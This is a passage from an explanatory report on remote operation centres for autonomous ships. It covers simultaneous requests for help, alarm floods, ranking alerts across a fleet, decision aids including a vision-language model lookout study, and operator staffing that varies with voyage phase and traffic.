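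Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut. With the alert, Waymo might have decided sooner to suspend the service, which it did almost an hour after requests surged. But the changes apply only to dark traffic lights, and the next surge may have another cause. Missy Cummings, co-author of the drone study with Mitchell, argued in Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

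The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so help may have been harder to deliver just when more cars needed it. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes in a post that some stalled cars blocked others. Agents may then have to free one car before they can help the one behind it. Two ships in a narrow channel could create the same problem, and they would take much longer to stop or turn around.

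### Few tests with ships

Researchers have published very little on ships that need help at the same time. MUNIN's session with alerts on two ships at once was inconclusive, and none of the ship experiments described so far measured how long a third or fourth ship waited for help.

In Colley and colleagues' driverless-car experiment, participants, who had no experience of remote control, had two minutes to resolve between one and four requests that arrived together. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. With three or four requests, the cars strayed 25 to 34 per cent further from the middle of the lane than with one. Requests also waited longer, and participants missed more of them. Some of this was unavoidable, since four requests in two minutes leave only 30 seconds for each. But the poorer steering suggests that participants also handled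 each request less well.

Raeissi and Farinelli simulated small autonomous boats monitoring water quality, with a computer model in place of the human operator. Each boat could join the queue for help or carry on alone, at the risk of a failure that would take the operator longer to fix. A boat that carried on alone had a 90 per cent chance of failure if its battery was low, 40 per cent if it was crossing a dangerous area and 20 per cent if it was about to lose its connection. Boats that learned when to stay out of the queue spent up to 68 per cent less time idle than boats that always joined it.

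The result shows that cutting unnecessary requests can shorten a queue considerably. A 20 per cent chance of failure may be acceptable for a boat collecting water data, but not for a cargo ship near rocks. The boats also learned while requests arrived at a fixed average rate, and Raeissi and Farinelli considered it very unlikely that two events would happen at exactly the same time. The simulation therefore included requests that overlapped by chance, but not requests that shared a common cause.

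### Reserve operators and shared fleets

Operators who share their ships can deal with most chance overlaps. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, explains the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to estimate the chance that a caller has to wait:

chance of waiting = B / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + B)

B = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

N is the number of operators, and A is the arrival rate multiplied by the service time. In the example, A is 0.125 for every six ships. In the table, there are still six ships per operator, but any free operator can answer any call.

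| Operators | Ships | Chance that a call has to wait | Longest wait if all ships call together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12.5% | 75 min |
| 2 | 12 | 2.8% | 75 min |
| 5 | 30 | 0.05% | 75 min |

(The formula gives 12.5 per cent for one operator, instead of 10.4, because it assumes a fleet so large that one ship already getting help makes no difference to the number that might call.)

When five operators share calls, only about one call in 2,000 has to wait. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a colleague who takes a call has to learn that ship's situation and leave their own ships for a while. Sharing also doesn't help when a surge affects the whole fleet, as the last column shows.

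Goodall compares occasional and simultaneous requests for help from self-driving cars. Goodall earlier estimated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support every vehicle in the United States if all of them drove themselves and each needed five minutes of remote help once in 397 hours. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency stopped all of them at once, Boston alone would need nearly eight times as many operators as the 19,072 estimated for the whole country.

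A small reserve of operators helps only a little in such a surge. If all 30 ships in one of MUNIN's groups needed help at once, the group's relief operator would cut the longest wait from 75 minutes to 60. The 30 ships would also share one situation room, so if two needed precise steering from land at the same time, one would have to wait however many operators were on duty.

A reserve helps much more when the surge affects only one operator's ships. With two people handling six ships in fog, the longest wait falls from 75 minutes to 30. If the second person is on call and arrives after 20 minutes, the longest wait is 45 minutes. An on-call reserve could therefore save a ship that can hold its position, but not one that needs a response within 60 seconds.

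A centre can also limit a surge by dividing its ships among operators more carefully. Suppose two operators have six ships each, and fog covers six of the 12. If all six foggy ships belong to one operator, the last waits 75 minutes unless the other operator steps in. If each operator has three, the longest wait is 30 minutes. But both operators then have to follow traffic in two unrelated areas every day, which makes routine switching harder. This split also gives no protection against a software fault or a lost data link.

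### Transfer to a second crew

SEAMLESS, a European project on automated short-sea and inland shipping, plans to transfer responsibility to another remote crew if several ships have problems at the same time, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. The project showed a fleet of several vessels operating in the Oslofjord in late May 2026, but SINTEF does not mention a transfer during that exercise.

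SINTEF also doesn't specify how many ships must be in trouble before a transfer, who decides, or how quickly the second crew has to respond. The first crew should probably keep the ship it is already helping and hand over the others, which avoids an extra switch. With a clear trigger, such as any second call that the first crew can't answer within a minute, an overloaded operator wouldn't have to ask for help.

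If the second crew takes three of the six ships in fog, it will be busy for 45 minutes and have less attention for any ships of its own. If its own ships are in the same fog, it can't help at all. A crew in another region, with a separate data link, would be a much better backup than one in the next room.

Software could choose which operator takes each ship. *Dynamic Task Allocation Algorithms within Intelligent Operator Support Concepts* (Brug, Van Der Waa and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm, tested in simulated experiments, that searches for the best way to divide supervision tasks based on each operator's capacity and to balance the work between operators. Such an algorithm should help when one operator is overloaded and another is free, but in a fleet-wide surge no operator has spare capacity.

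### Triage and staggered schedules

Helping the most urgent ship first can save ships without extra staff. Suppose ships A, B and C call at almost the same time, and each needs 15 minutes of the operator's attention. A can wait 40 minutes for help to start, B can wait 20 and C only five. An operator who answers in the order A, B, C reaches C after 30 minutes, which is too late. An operator who answers in the order C, B, A reaches all three in time. But if B could also wait only five minutes, no order would save both B and C.

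Raeissi and Farinelli mention another common rule, doing the shortest job first. This lowers the average wait, but it could leave a ship with a long and urgent problem until last.

The operator could instead give every ship a brief instruction first, such as to slow down or hold its position. If each instruction took two minutes, the sixth ship would wait ten minutes for its first command instead of 75. The surge would take 102 minutes instead of 90, because the operator would deal with each ship twice. This approach is probably better whenever a short instruction can make a ship safe. It also depends on displays that show which ships can't wait even ten minutes.

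A centre can stagger the demand it can plan for. If two ships each need 15 minutes of close attention to enter port, scheduling them to arrive 20 minutes apart prevents an overlap. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found a similar effect with remotely driven trucks. Six operators for every ten trucks were enough to complete all the trips with almost no queue. Starting at 08:00 instead of midnight or 05:00 reduced the number of operators needed, and gaps between trips let each operator drive more trucks. The trucks could wait between trips, but a ship may have to arrive with the tide or lose its berth. Schedules also can't prevent surges from fog or equipment failures, although a company could delay departures when the forecast is bad.

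### Ships that can wait safely

The most reliable remedy is to design ships that stay safe until an operator responds. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires that a truck's safety not depend on a reply from its remote staff. If nobody replies, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. If ships met the same standard, the fog surge would cause delays of up to 75 minutes but no accidents.

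Christensen and colleagues describe a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, under which a ship should enter a predefined fallback state when it goes beyond the limits of its capabilities. If a company assigned six ships to one operator, each ship would need to be able to hold that state for at least the longest time the company expects it to wait for the operator, plus the time the operator needs to understand the situation.

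This requirement is hard to meet at sea. A ship that stops its engines in a one-knot current drifts about 1.25 nautical miles in 75 minutes and could run aground near a coast. To hold its position, a ship needs working engines and a reliable position fix, so this fallback could fail when satellite-navigation interference leaves several ships needing it. Anchoring requires a suitable depth and seabed, and slowing down in a narrow channel can block the ships behind.

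A stationary ship can also endanger the rest of its own fleet. Jeans reported for Reuters that an uncrewed vessel stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, another hit the stalled vessel, went over its deck and crashed back into the water. A company therefore has to test its fallback with several ships stopping in the same area, as well as with one ship on an empty sea.

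## How can alarms and decision aids direct an operator to the right ship?

Alarms can direct an operator to the right ship if there are few enough to read and the system ranks them by how soon each ship needs a person. Many ships produce too many alarms even for their own bridge crew, and the international rules for ranking alarms cover only one ship at a time. Software that explains a problem and proposes a manoeuvre may save time, but in the test closest to this arrangement, navigators overrode good plans as often as they let bad ones go ahead.

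### From one noisy bridge to a flood

The usual threshold for an alarm flood comes from process industries such as oil refining. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, defines a flood as starting when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These figures come from the American standard ANSI/ISA-18.2-2016 and a British guide, EEMUA 191. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), adapts the American one.

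If a ship raises three alarms in ten minutes, an officer on its bridge can probably cope for a while. At that rate, an operator supervising three ships would get nine alarms, just under the threshold for a flood. Four ships would produce 12, and six would produce 18, well above it. With six ships, the flood would continue even after each ship had dropped to one alarm in ten minutes, because the total would still be six, too many for the flood to end.

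A comfortable alarm rate is much lower than the flood threshold. The IChemE guidance sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. ISA, the society behind the American standard, considers about 12 an hour the most an operator can manage. If one operator supervises six ships, the IChemE target allows each ship only about one alarm an hour, covering navigation, machinery and everything else.

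Real ships raise far more alarms. Schliemann-Haug (2024) recorded every bridge alarm on overnight voyages by two modern passenger ships of the same design. The study, *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, was done for Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships. The first column of figures gives the hourly average for the two ships, and the second shows what six such bridges would produce together in ten minutes. The numbers are the same because both cover one hour of sailing in total.

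| Waters | Alarms per hour, one bridge | Alarms per ten minutes, six bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Coastal | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Confined, such as harbours | 27.9 | 27.9 |

If a company forwarded every bridge alarm to its remote operation centre, as the table assumes, an operator with six ships on the open sea would always be just below the flood threshold, and one with six ships near the coast would far exceed it. These alarm loads exclude machinery alarms. On one voyage, the engine control room received 728 alarms while the bridge received 352. An autonomous ship would not need to send all of these ashore, since many are meant for a person who is steering.

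One ship can reach the threshold alone. During a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, Schliemann-Haug's team counted 163 bridge alarms in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about ten every ten minutes. The two officers guessed 50 to 70. They had largely stopped using the alarms and were looking out of the window instead, while a lookout muted the alarms. A remote operator can fall back only on camera pictures, and must divide their attention between several ships' cameras.

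Such rates can be avoided. In the engine control room of a chemical tanker, the team heard three alarms over an eight-hour period that included a departure and an arrival.

### Priorities within one ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) calls all these messages "alerts" and reserves "alarm" for the more serious ones. Its *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) defines four alert priorities.

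| Priority | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship; someone must act at once |
| Alarm | A condition that needs immediate attention and action |
| Warning | A condition that needs immediate attention because it may become hazardous |
| Caution | A condition that needs more than ordinary attention |

By default, the bridge display groups alerts by priority and lists them within each group in the order they occurred. This is reasonable on one ship, where the bridge team knows the surroundings and can judge which alarm matters most. IMO's general code on alerts covers only alerts on board a ship.

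In a combined list for six ships, an alarm from a ship with an hour to spare would have the same priority as one from a ship with two minutes, and the older alarm would come first. The priorities also don't show whether a ship can deal with the problem by itself.

The rule for unanswered warnings would add to the confusion. The system has to repeat an unacknowledged warning or raise it to an alarm within five minutes. Five minutes without an answer suggests that an officer on a bridge has missed the warning, but an operator in a remote operation centre may just be helping another ship. During a 12-minute intervention, every unanswered warning from the other five ships would sound again or become an alarm, even if those ships were in no more danger than before. The operator would then have to acknowledge each one separately.

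The priorities don't work well on ships either. Schliemann-Haug found that none of the officers interviewed distinguished between alarms and warnings, even when told about the difference. IMPA (2026), the international association of ship pilots, reports that the IMO sub-committee writing a standard for engine-room alerts rejected the approach used for bridges. At an IMO meeting that January, IMarEST (2026), a professional institute for marine engineers, pointed out that the bridge standard was designed for a place where someone is always on duty. A remote operation centre is also always staffed, but its operator can't attend to every ship all the time.

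### Ranking three ships

To rank alarms across a fleet, the system needs to estimate how long the operator has left to act, how severe the outcome would be, and whether the ship can cope alone. The first of these gives a deadline for turning to each ship:

latest start = last moment to act − time the operator needs

The ship that the operator must start dealing with soonest goes to the top of the list. That start time has to allow for rebuilding the traffic picture before acting. If a ship has a safe fallback, the last moment to act is shortly before the fallback runs out. If the operator can't reach every ship in time, severity determines which ships get help.

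Suppose three ships raise alerts within a few seconds of each other. All the figures are invented.

| | Ship A | Ship B | Ship C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Engine shutting down on the open ocean | Ferry crossing ahead | Two position readings disagree near a shoal |
| Place in a bridge-style list | 1st (alarm) | 2nd (alarm) | 3rd (warning) |
| Can the ship cope alone? | Yes, it can drift for hours | Probably, it will turn in 2 minutes | No, it can't tell which position is right |
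| Last moment to act | 5 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time the operator needs | 6 minutes | 1 minute, to check the turn | 3 minutes |
| Latest start | Almost 5 hours | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Place in a fleet ranking | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

An operator who follows the fleet ranking finishes with C after three minutes, confirms after four that B has turned safely, and then has plenty of time for A. An operator who follows the bridge-style list spends the first six minutes on A. By then it is too late to save C, or to save B if its turn has failed.

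Suppose another vessel blocks B's turn, so that B also needs three minutes of the operator's time. The operator must then start helping both B and C within two minutes, but can fully help only one. If B, the ferry, is carrying passengers and C has nobody aboard, B should come first. A quick order to stop might still save C.

The ranking will be wrong if the estimates behind it are wrong, and some of them come from the software that is having trouble. C is on the list because its two position readings disagree. If both were wrong in the same way, there would be no alert. The list also shouldn't send the operator to a new ship whenever an estimate changes by a few seconds, because each switch takes time. None of the ship experiments described so far compared ways of ranking simultaneous alarms, so a company would have to test its own.

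### Missed events and false alarms

A company also has to decide how sensitive a ship's alarms should be. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters with other vessels in a month, ten of them dangerous. The table compares two hypothetical settings for the collision alarm.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters that raise an alarm | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless encounters that raise an alarm | 99 of 990 | 20 of 990 |
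| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 26% |

The sensitive setting would be safer if operators responded to every alarm in time, but it gives them 11 false alarms for every real one, so they may start to ignore it. If they respond in time to 95 per cent of real alarms on the strict setting and 60 per cent on the sensitive one, they deal with 6.7 and 5.4 dangerous encounters respectively. If the response rate on the strict setting stays at 95 per cent, that setting is better whenever the rate on the sensitive one is below about 74 per cent.

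Schliemann-Haug's interviews and observations suggest that officers stop responding to alarms. Bridge crews generally ignored an alert for crossing a marked area on the chart, and an experienced chief mate said that everyone aboard had become numb to it. The captain of one of the world's ten largest cruise ships counted 2,748 navigation alarms in 14 days and worried that the bridge team would miss an important one. This evidence does not show how many real problems officers miss because they ignore alarms.

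Some captains reduce the number of alarms themselves. One of the two passenger ships used the company's settings and had 352 alarms, while the other used more relaxed settings chosen by its captain and had 105. Differences in traffic and harbour shape probably explain part of the gap. If operators in a remote operation centre each adjusted the settings on their own ships, their colleagues could be unsure what the absence of an alarm meant.

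The IChemE guidance recommends starting with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. A common fix for an alarm that flickers on and off is a short delay before it sounds. But hours before *Viking Sky* lost power, its low-oil alarms also cleared within seconds, and a delay could have hidden them. A safer filter would silence a single flicker but report an alarm that had come and gone several times that morning.

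A centre can also combine alarms that have the same cause. If four ships lose their satellite positions together, one message naming all four is easier to understand than four separate ones. The IMO standard recommends no more than one alert per situation where practicable, but this recommendation is for alerts on a single ship.

### Porathe's display and the traffic lights

An operator who has turned to the right ship must still understand its problem. Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop display", which appears when an alarm sounds and shows only the most critical information. In Porathe's sketch, a vessel that should give way is approaching from the port side. An orange border indicates a warning that needs no manual action, and an icon shows the approaching vessel as someone on the bridge would see it. A red pie chart counts down to the manoeuvre that the autonomous ship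 will make if the operator doesn't respond.

The display also shows the weather, the automation's analysis of the situation and its proposed action. The operator can choose an alternative with a click or, as a last resort, take manual control. For a machinery problem, one alternative might be to postpone an engine shutdown. Porathe thinks *Viking Sky*'s crew should have had that choice, since sheltered water was only about half an hour away. However, running the engines on so little oil could have damaged them.

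Porathe also proposes giving each operator a scheduled "readiness level" with a maximum response time. A ship's automation could use that limit to request help earlier when its operator is likely to respond slowly.

Porathe presents this as a concept, without test results, and acknowledges that the display depends on the automation understanding the situation correctly. The display also deals with only one ship at a time. Ranking a fleet by countdown would be a mistake, because a ship with a short countdown may be about to resolve its problem without help. In the three-ship example, B would rank first, and C would have no countdown because it has no plan.

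The "traffic light" displays that Massterly is developing with Kongsberg Maritime are meant to help an operator notice which ship needs attention. Massterly distinguishes a "low attention view" for supervising a fleet from a "high attention view" for controlling one ship. The coloured lights, reported by Workboat365, belong to the low attention view. But according to Kongsberg, Massterly's three-ship trial covers engineering work, such as power management and ballast water. Lights developed for that work may not help much in choosing between two ships in traffic.

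A single colour per ship is quick to read, but it has to summarise a lot of information. Suppose each light depends on 50 independent checks, and each check gives a false warning 0.5 per cent of the time. Each ship's light would then be wrongly yellow or red 22 per cent of the time, and at least one of six lights would be wrong 78 per cent of the time. Operators would soon get used to false warnings. Colour alone also can't show which of three red ships needs attention first, though showing the minutes left beside each light would help.

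In *Remote Supervision of Autonomous Ships*, Braseth, Kaarstad and Høstmark (2023) offer more general principles for fleet displays, based on earlier simulations and a workshop with navigators. They also consider how a display can help operators look ahead, but say the principles need to be more specific before designers apply them to real operations.

### Intervening only when needed

A Norwegian simulator experiment from 2024 tested an arrangement much like Porathe's. The system notified a navigator of a difficult situation and showed its planned manoeuvre on the chart. One or two minutes later, it carried out the plan unless the navigator intervened. The researchers chose this interval because earlier notifications would be less accurate and cause more false alarms or missed events.

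Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight encounters based on real traffic at a Norwegian ferry crossing, 56 runs in total. The researchers scripted the ship's manoeuvres and made some of them dangerous or poor. Experts independently judged which encounters needed an intervention. The published totals imply that four of the eight did, or 28 of the 56 runs.

The officers did well in simple traffic and worse in complex traffic. Overall, they failed to intervene when they should have exactly as often as they intervened when they shouldn't have. The results for individual officers and encounters imply that each kind of mistake happened in at least seven of the 28 runs where it was possible.

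The officers differed widely in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight encounters, catching all four bad plans but also overriding three good ones. Another intervened only twice, so at least two bad plans got through.

In the hardest encounter, a ferry gave way to a cruise ship although the rules did not require it to. Five of the seven officers intervened unnecessarily, and two of them brought their own ship dangerously close to another vessel. Interviews afterwards showed that they had not noticed this and thought they had acted well.

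Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others, so asking operators whether they understand a plan is a poor way to check their judgement. Several officers who intervened unnecessarily said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre sooner. A button that approves the plan for immediate execution would let an operator start the manoeuvre sooner without taking control, and then return to the other ships.

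Seven officers are too few to give a reliable error rate, and each had only one ship. An operator coming from another ship would spend part of the minute or two switching. Half the encounters needed an intervention, far more than any company would accept in service. This may have made the officers more suspicious than operators who have learned to rely on their automation, so real operators might override fewer good plans but miss more bad ones. The experiment did not compare officers with and without a decision aid, but Veitch and colleagues made that comparison and found that people performed worse without one.

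### An AI lookout

Conventional collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds, so it can miss hazards that depend on what an object means. For example, a small flag on a buoy may indicate that divers are in the water. In a December 2025 study, Christensen and colleagues tested how well vision-language models (AI systems that interpret images and text) could recognise such hazards and choose a fallback manoeuvre.

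The test used 40 scenes from one harbour, ten each with a fire, a diver flag, a person in the water or a sign. Some of the fires and signs were added with AI image editing. A separate AI model scored each tested model's descriptions of the hazard, its implications and a safe response from 0 to 1. The highest average score was 0.87, from a model that took 30 seconds. A faster model scored 0.83 in under six seconds. The difference in speed matters because 30 seconds is longer than the shorter of the two critical time windows that Veitch and colleagues used.

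Choosing a manoeuvre was harder. In each scene, the models chose between staying put and up to 15 numbered paths, and at least 11 people marked which choices were acceptable. The best model made an acceptable choice in 68 per cent of scenes, compared with 45 per cent for always staying put and 50 per cent for always taking the path furthest to starboard. The test had only 40 scenes, so the margins of error overlap.

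The models did worst on small or distant hazards. About 64 per cent of their answers on diver flags scored in the lowest quarter of all answers, compared with 1 per cent for fires. Some answers gave sensible-sounding advice, such as slowing down, without identifying the hazard. An operator switching from another ship might read that advice first and assume that the software had detected the danger.

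Christensen and colleagues then tested the system on the water with one vessel, running a diver-flag scenario five times. A person triggered the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator on land then took control and brought the vessel to the dock. The operators wanted short phrases instead of dense text, hazards marked on the camera image, and a constant display of who was in control.

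Christensen and colleagues point out that their study does not test one person supervising several vessels. They also made only a small check of the software that would trigger the alerts, so it is still unclear how often the system would miss hazards or raise false alarms in service. With six ships, one false alarm per ship per hour would be enough to reach the operator's target of one alarm every ten minutes, and any real alarms would exceed it.

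Newer models may well be faster and better at spotting a diver flag, but that alone would not show that they help an operator choose between ships. A test of this would need several ships in trouble at once, along with some false alarms and some hazards that the software misses. It would mainly measure which ship the operator turned to first and whether help reached each ship in time.

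## Should the number of ships change with voyage phase and traffic?

The number of ships should change with voyage phase and traffic. An operator who can supervise six ships in mid-ocean may be able to handle only one that is entering port, so a fixed ratio either wastes capacity for most of a voyage or becomes unsafe at the end. For this reason, *JIP Autonomous Shipping* (Van den Broek, 2019), a report for the research organisation TNO, argues that nobody can give an absolute number of ships per operator.

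Suppose a company has 18 ships, and each spends 80 per cent of its time on the open sea, 15 per cent near a coast and 5 per cent approaching port. A ship takes up one-sixth of an operator on the open sea, one-third near a coast and a whole operator when approaching port. The company would need 18 operators on watch if it always staffed for every ship to be approaching port, but if it staffed only for the open sea, it would have three and be short of people whenever a ship neared land. Average demand is 4.2 operators. If arrivals are independent, three or more ships will be approaching port together about 6 per cent of the time, and the company will then need more than 4.2 operators but far fewer than 18.

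### What changes the demand

Van den Broek explains the change with two properties of a ship. Self-sufficiency is the range of conditions it can cope with, and self-directedness is the range its owner allows it to handle without human input. A ship can cope with nearly everything it meets on the open ocean, but in a busy harbour a person has to handle what it can't. A ship whose self-directedness exceeds its self-sufficiency is dangerous because it acts alone in situations it can't handle. It also sends few requests for help, which could make a high number of ships per operator look safe when it isn't.

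The table lists the main factors that change how much attention a ship needs, and how early a centre is likely to know about each one.

| Factor | Effect on the operator's work | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage phase | Less room and more manoeuvres near port | Days or hours, from the voyage plan |
| Traffic density | More vessels to follow, and intentions that are harder to read | Hours for a busy strait, minutes for a particular encounter |
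| Visibility | Cameras show less, so each check takes longer | Hours, if the forecast is right |
| Weather | Route changes, and less control at low speed | Days or hours |
| Link quality | Late or missing pictures and commands | Hours for a known gap in coverage, none for a failure |
| Condition of the ship | Closer monitoring of a weak engine or sensor | Days for a known defect, none for a new one |

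Communication also adds to the operator's workload. Van den Broek cites research on naval frigates which found that people have difficulty combining communication with their main task. Calls are most frequent near port, where ships also need the closest watching.

These factors also make one another worse. A coastal ship in fog with a poor data link may need an operator's full attention, even if the voyage plan allows for only a third of it.

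### A budget for one watch

A centre can add up these shares for each operator. The table uses the same invented shares as before.

| Ships | Demand | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three on the open sea | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three on the open sea, one near a coast | 5/6 | 1 |
| The same four, plus one approaching port | 1 5/6 | 2 |
| Three on the open sea, and the coastal ship begins its approach | 1 1/2 | 2 |

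The last row still has four ships, but one has moved into its next phase, and that change alone requires a second person.

Colley and colleagues quote a similar question from research on driverless carts: how many extra operators do the other carts need when an operator takes over one of them? With these shares, one extra operator can supervise the three open-sea ships and still have time to spare. If those three ships were near a coast, they would take up all of that operator's time.

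A demand of 5/6 is already high, because it means the operator is busy 83 per cent of the time, above the 70 per cent limit that Cummings and Mitchell took from earlier studies. Under that limit, one operator could supervise four ships on the open sea, or two on the open sea and one near a coast. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to the port approach. Its share is one, which means the operator should have no other ship, even if the approach includes some quiet minutes.

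The shares are the weakest part of the budget. One-sixth simply restates MUNIN's planning assumption of six ships per operator, and Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively with current displays. A centre would have to measure the shares for each voyage phase in a simulator, using its own displays.

### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose an operator is supervising ships A, B and C on the open sea and ship D near a coast. D is due to begin a 90-minute approach to port at 14:00, so a colleague comes on duty from 13:45 to 15:30 to supervise the other three.

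If a berth becomes free early and D starts at 13:00, the operator has 1.5 times as much work as one person can handle for the next 45 minutes. The operator gives D full attention and stops checking A, B and C. A ship last checked at 12:20 then waits at least 85 minutes for its next check, compared with 50 minutes in MUNIN's ten-minute routine.

A delay can be worse. If D starts at 15:00, the colleague spends 75 minutes on duty before the operator needs help, then leaves half an hour into the approach. The operator must supervise all four ships alone for the remaining hour.

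The estimated shares can be wrong as well as the times. Unexpected fog that doubled every ship's share would raise the demand from 5/6 to 1 2/3 before D began its approach. The true shares can exceed the estimates by 20 per cent at a demand of 5/6, and by 50 per cent at 2/3, before the operator runs out of time. That larger margin for error is a better reason to stay below 70 per cent than the precise value of the limit.

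If D can't wait outside the port, the centre has to find another person at short notice, which is hard. Rizvanolli and John (2025), in *Next Generation Maritime Workforce Planning*, point out that seafarers are already on the ship and can respond to unexpected tasks, while a centre has to schedule its staff in advance.

Rizvanolli and John used planning software to work out the crew of a 100-metre container ship that normally sails with 11 people. Moving the navigational watch ashore left nine people on board and required three officers on land, so the total rose to 12. If the same three officers could also cover a second ship of this kind, the two ships would need 21 people in total, one fewer than with their normal crews. But they warn that a centre's workload would rise substantially if two of its ships reached port at the same time. Adding one officer to cover those arrivals would cancel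 the saving.

### TNO's shared fleet

TNO has proposed that several operators share a whole fleet, an arrangement it calls "many-to-many". Software assigns the work as demand changes, so no operator has a permanent list of ships. The concept assumes ships that no longer need permanent supervision, and few ships that sail today would meet that condition.

MUNIN's operators would have visited every ship each hour. Van den Broek considers it unfeasible to stay aware of every ship by constantly moving from one to the next, and proposes instead that particular events call an operator to a ship:

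- the ship reaches a preset point in its voyage, such as the start of a harbour approach
- software detects unusual behaviour, which may be an early sign of trouble
- the ship reports a problem of its own, such as a sensor that works poorly in the current conditions or uncertainty about nearby vessels.

The operator then rebuilds the traffic picture, assesses the risk and decides whether to intervene. If that ship takes up all of the operator's attention, a colleague in the same centre or another one takes over the operator's other ships. If everything else fails, the ship slows down and holds its position.

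Besides the early prompts, *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* includes a progressive disclosure display, which shows a little information at first and more as the operator needs it. It also includes the algorithm from Brug and colleagues that balances the work within each operator's capacity. The algorithm uses iterative deepening depth-first search, which follows one chain of choices at a time to a set depth, then starts again with a greater depth. An efficient search matters because even 12 ships can be assigned to three operators in 531,441 ways.

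Suppose two operators share the five ships in the third row of the budget table. Both stay within capacity only if one takes the port approach and the other takes the remaining four ships. The load can't be split evenly, at 11/12 each, because one operator has to handle the whole port approach.

Now suppose they share two coastal ships and four on the open sea. Each operator could take one coastal ship and two on the open sea, for a load of 2/3 each. Or one could take both coastal ships and the other all four on the open sea, again for a load of 2/3 each. Both arrangements satisfy a rule based only on capacity and balance equally well. But in the second, the operator with the coastal ships is more likely to have two ships in difficult traffic at once, and the other operator has more ships to switch between.

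An older method used at TNO, cognitive task load analysis, would help tell them apart. Its developer, Mark Neerincx, describes load by how much of a person's time is occupied, how demanding the thinking is, and how often the person switches between sets of tasks. *Cognitive task load analysis* reports experiments in which each factor affected performance and mental effort. It also reports an analysis of a future naval control centre that identified risks of overload. The shares in the budget above measure only the first factor, the time occupied.

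Brug and colleagues found in simulated experiments that their algorithm distributed complex operations effectively without excessive computing. This shows that the software can solve the allocation problem when it receives correct workload figures, but not that people can keep up with the changes it makes.

TNO's *Autonomous detection and moving of containers* (2023) describes the practical demonstration at the end of the MOSES project, which showed a robotic crane for an uncrewed feeder ship. The crane can detect people and cars, move containers by itself, and build a three-dimensional model that helps a remote operator understand the situation. In the accompanying control-centre concept, several operators handle several loading and unloading operations at once. A crane can usually stop if an operator is slow to respond, but a ship in a channel often can't. No one appears to have published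 a test of several people using TNO's system to share a fleet of moving ships.

### The swarm-size experiment

Under any flexible ratio, the number of ships each operator supervises rises and falls during a watch. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether such changes themselves affect workload, using simulated drones and 34 people recruited online.

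Participants watched seven-second clips of drones flying across a map. Each drone was red, blue, green or yellow, and one disappeared between two and four seconds into the clip. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Guessing the colour would be correct about a quarter of the time.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 18 |
| Drones in a clip | 4 to 20 | 8 to 24 |
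| Change from one clip to the next | 0 or 2 | 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 |
| Repetitions of each change | 4 | 3 |

Hunt and colleagues compared workload ratings after a change in the number of drones with ratings for the same number when it hadn't changed from the previous clip. Participants rated their workload the same or lower after an increase of two drones, and the same or higher after a decrease of two. For example, ten drones tended to feel easier after eight than after 12. Hunt and colleagues call the effect of a decrease "workload residue". Decreases of four gave a similar but weaker pattern, and the effect on workload disappeared with changes of eight or more.

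Small changes in the number, by contrast, made little difference to accuracy, but participants were less accurate when the number rose by eight and more accurate when it fell by eight. They also reported slightly more surprise at increases (about 2.3 on a five-point scale) than at decreases (about 1.9).

Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change "resets" the operator. But they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it instead. A simpler possible explanation is that people based each rating on their previous one, so that a rating of 5 for 12 drones raised the next rating for 10. After a large jump, they would have rated the clip afresh. In that case, the earlier clip affected the ratings and not the workload itself. The effects were also modest, and Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests.

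The results apply only loosely to ships. Each clip lasted seven seconds, so the experiment can't show whether effort persists after a two-hour port approach. The participants knew nothing about individual drones and gave no commands, while an operator who receives a ship has to learn its route, traffic and faults. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems than watching for changes.

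They suggest increasing the number in small steps and reducing it in larger ones. This makes sense for ships too, though mainly because operators need time to understand each new ship. An operator who has just finished a port approach should get the other ships back one at a time. Changing the number isn't necessarily harmful. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier research on drone control in which people did better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

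### The cost of moving ships

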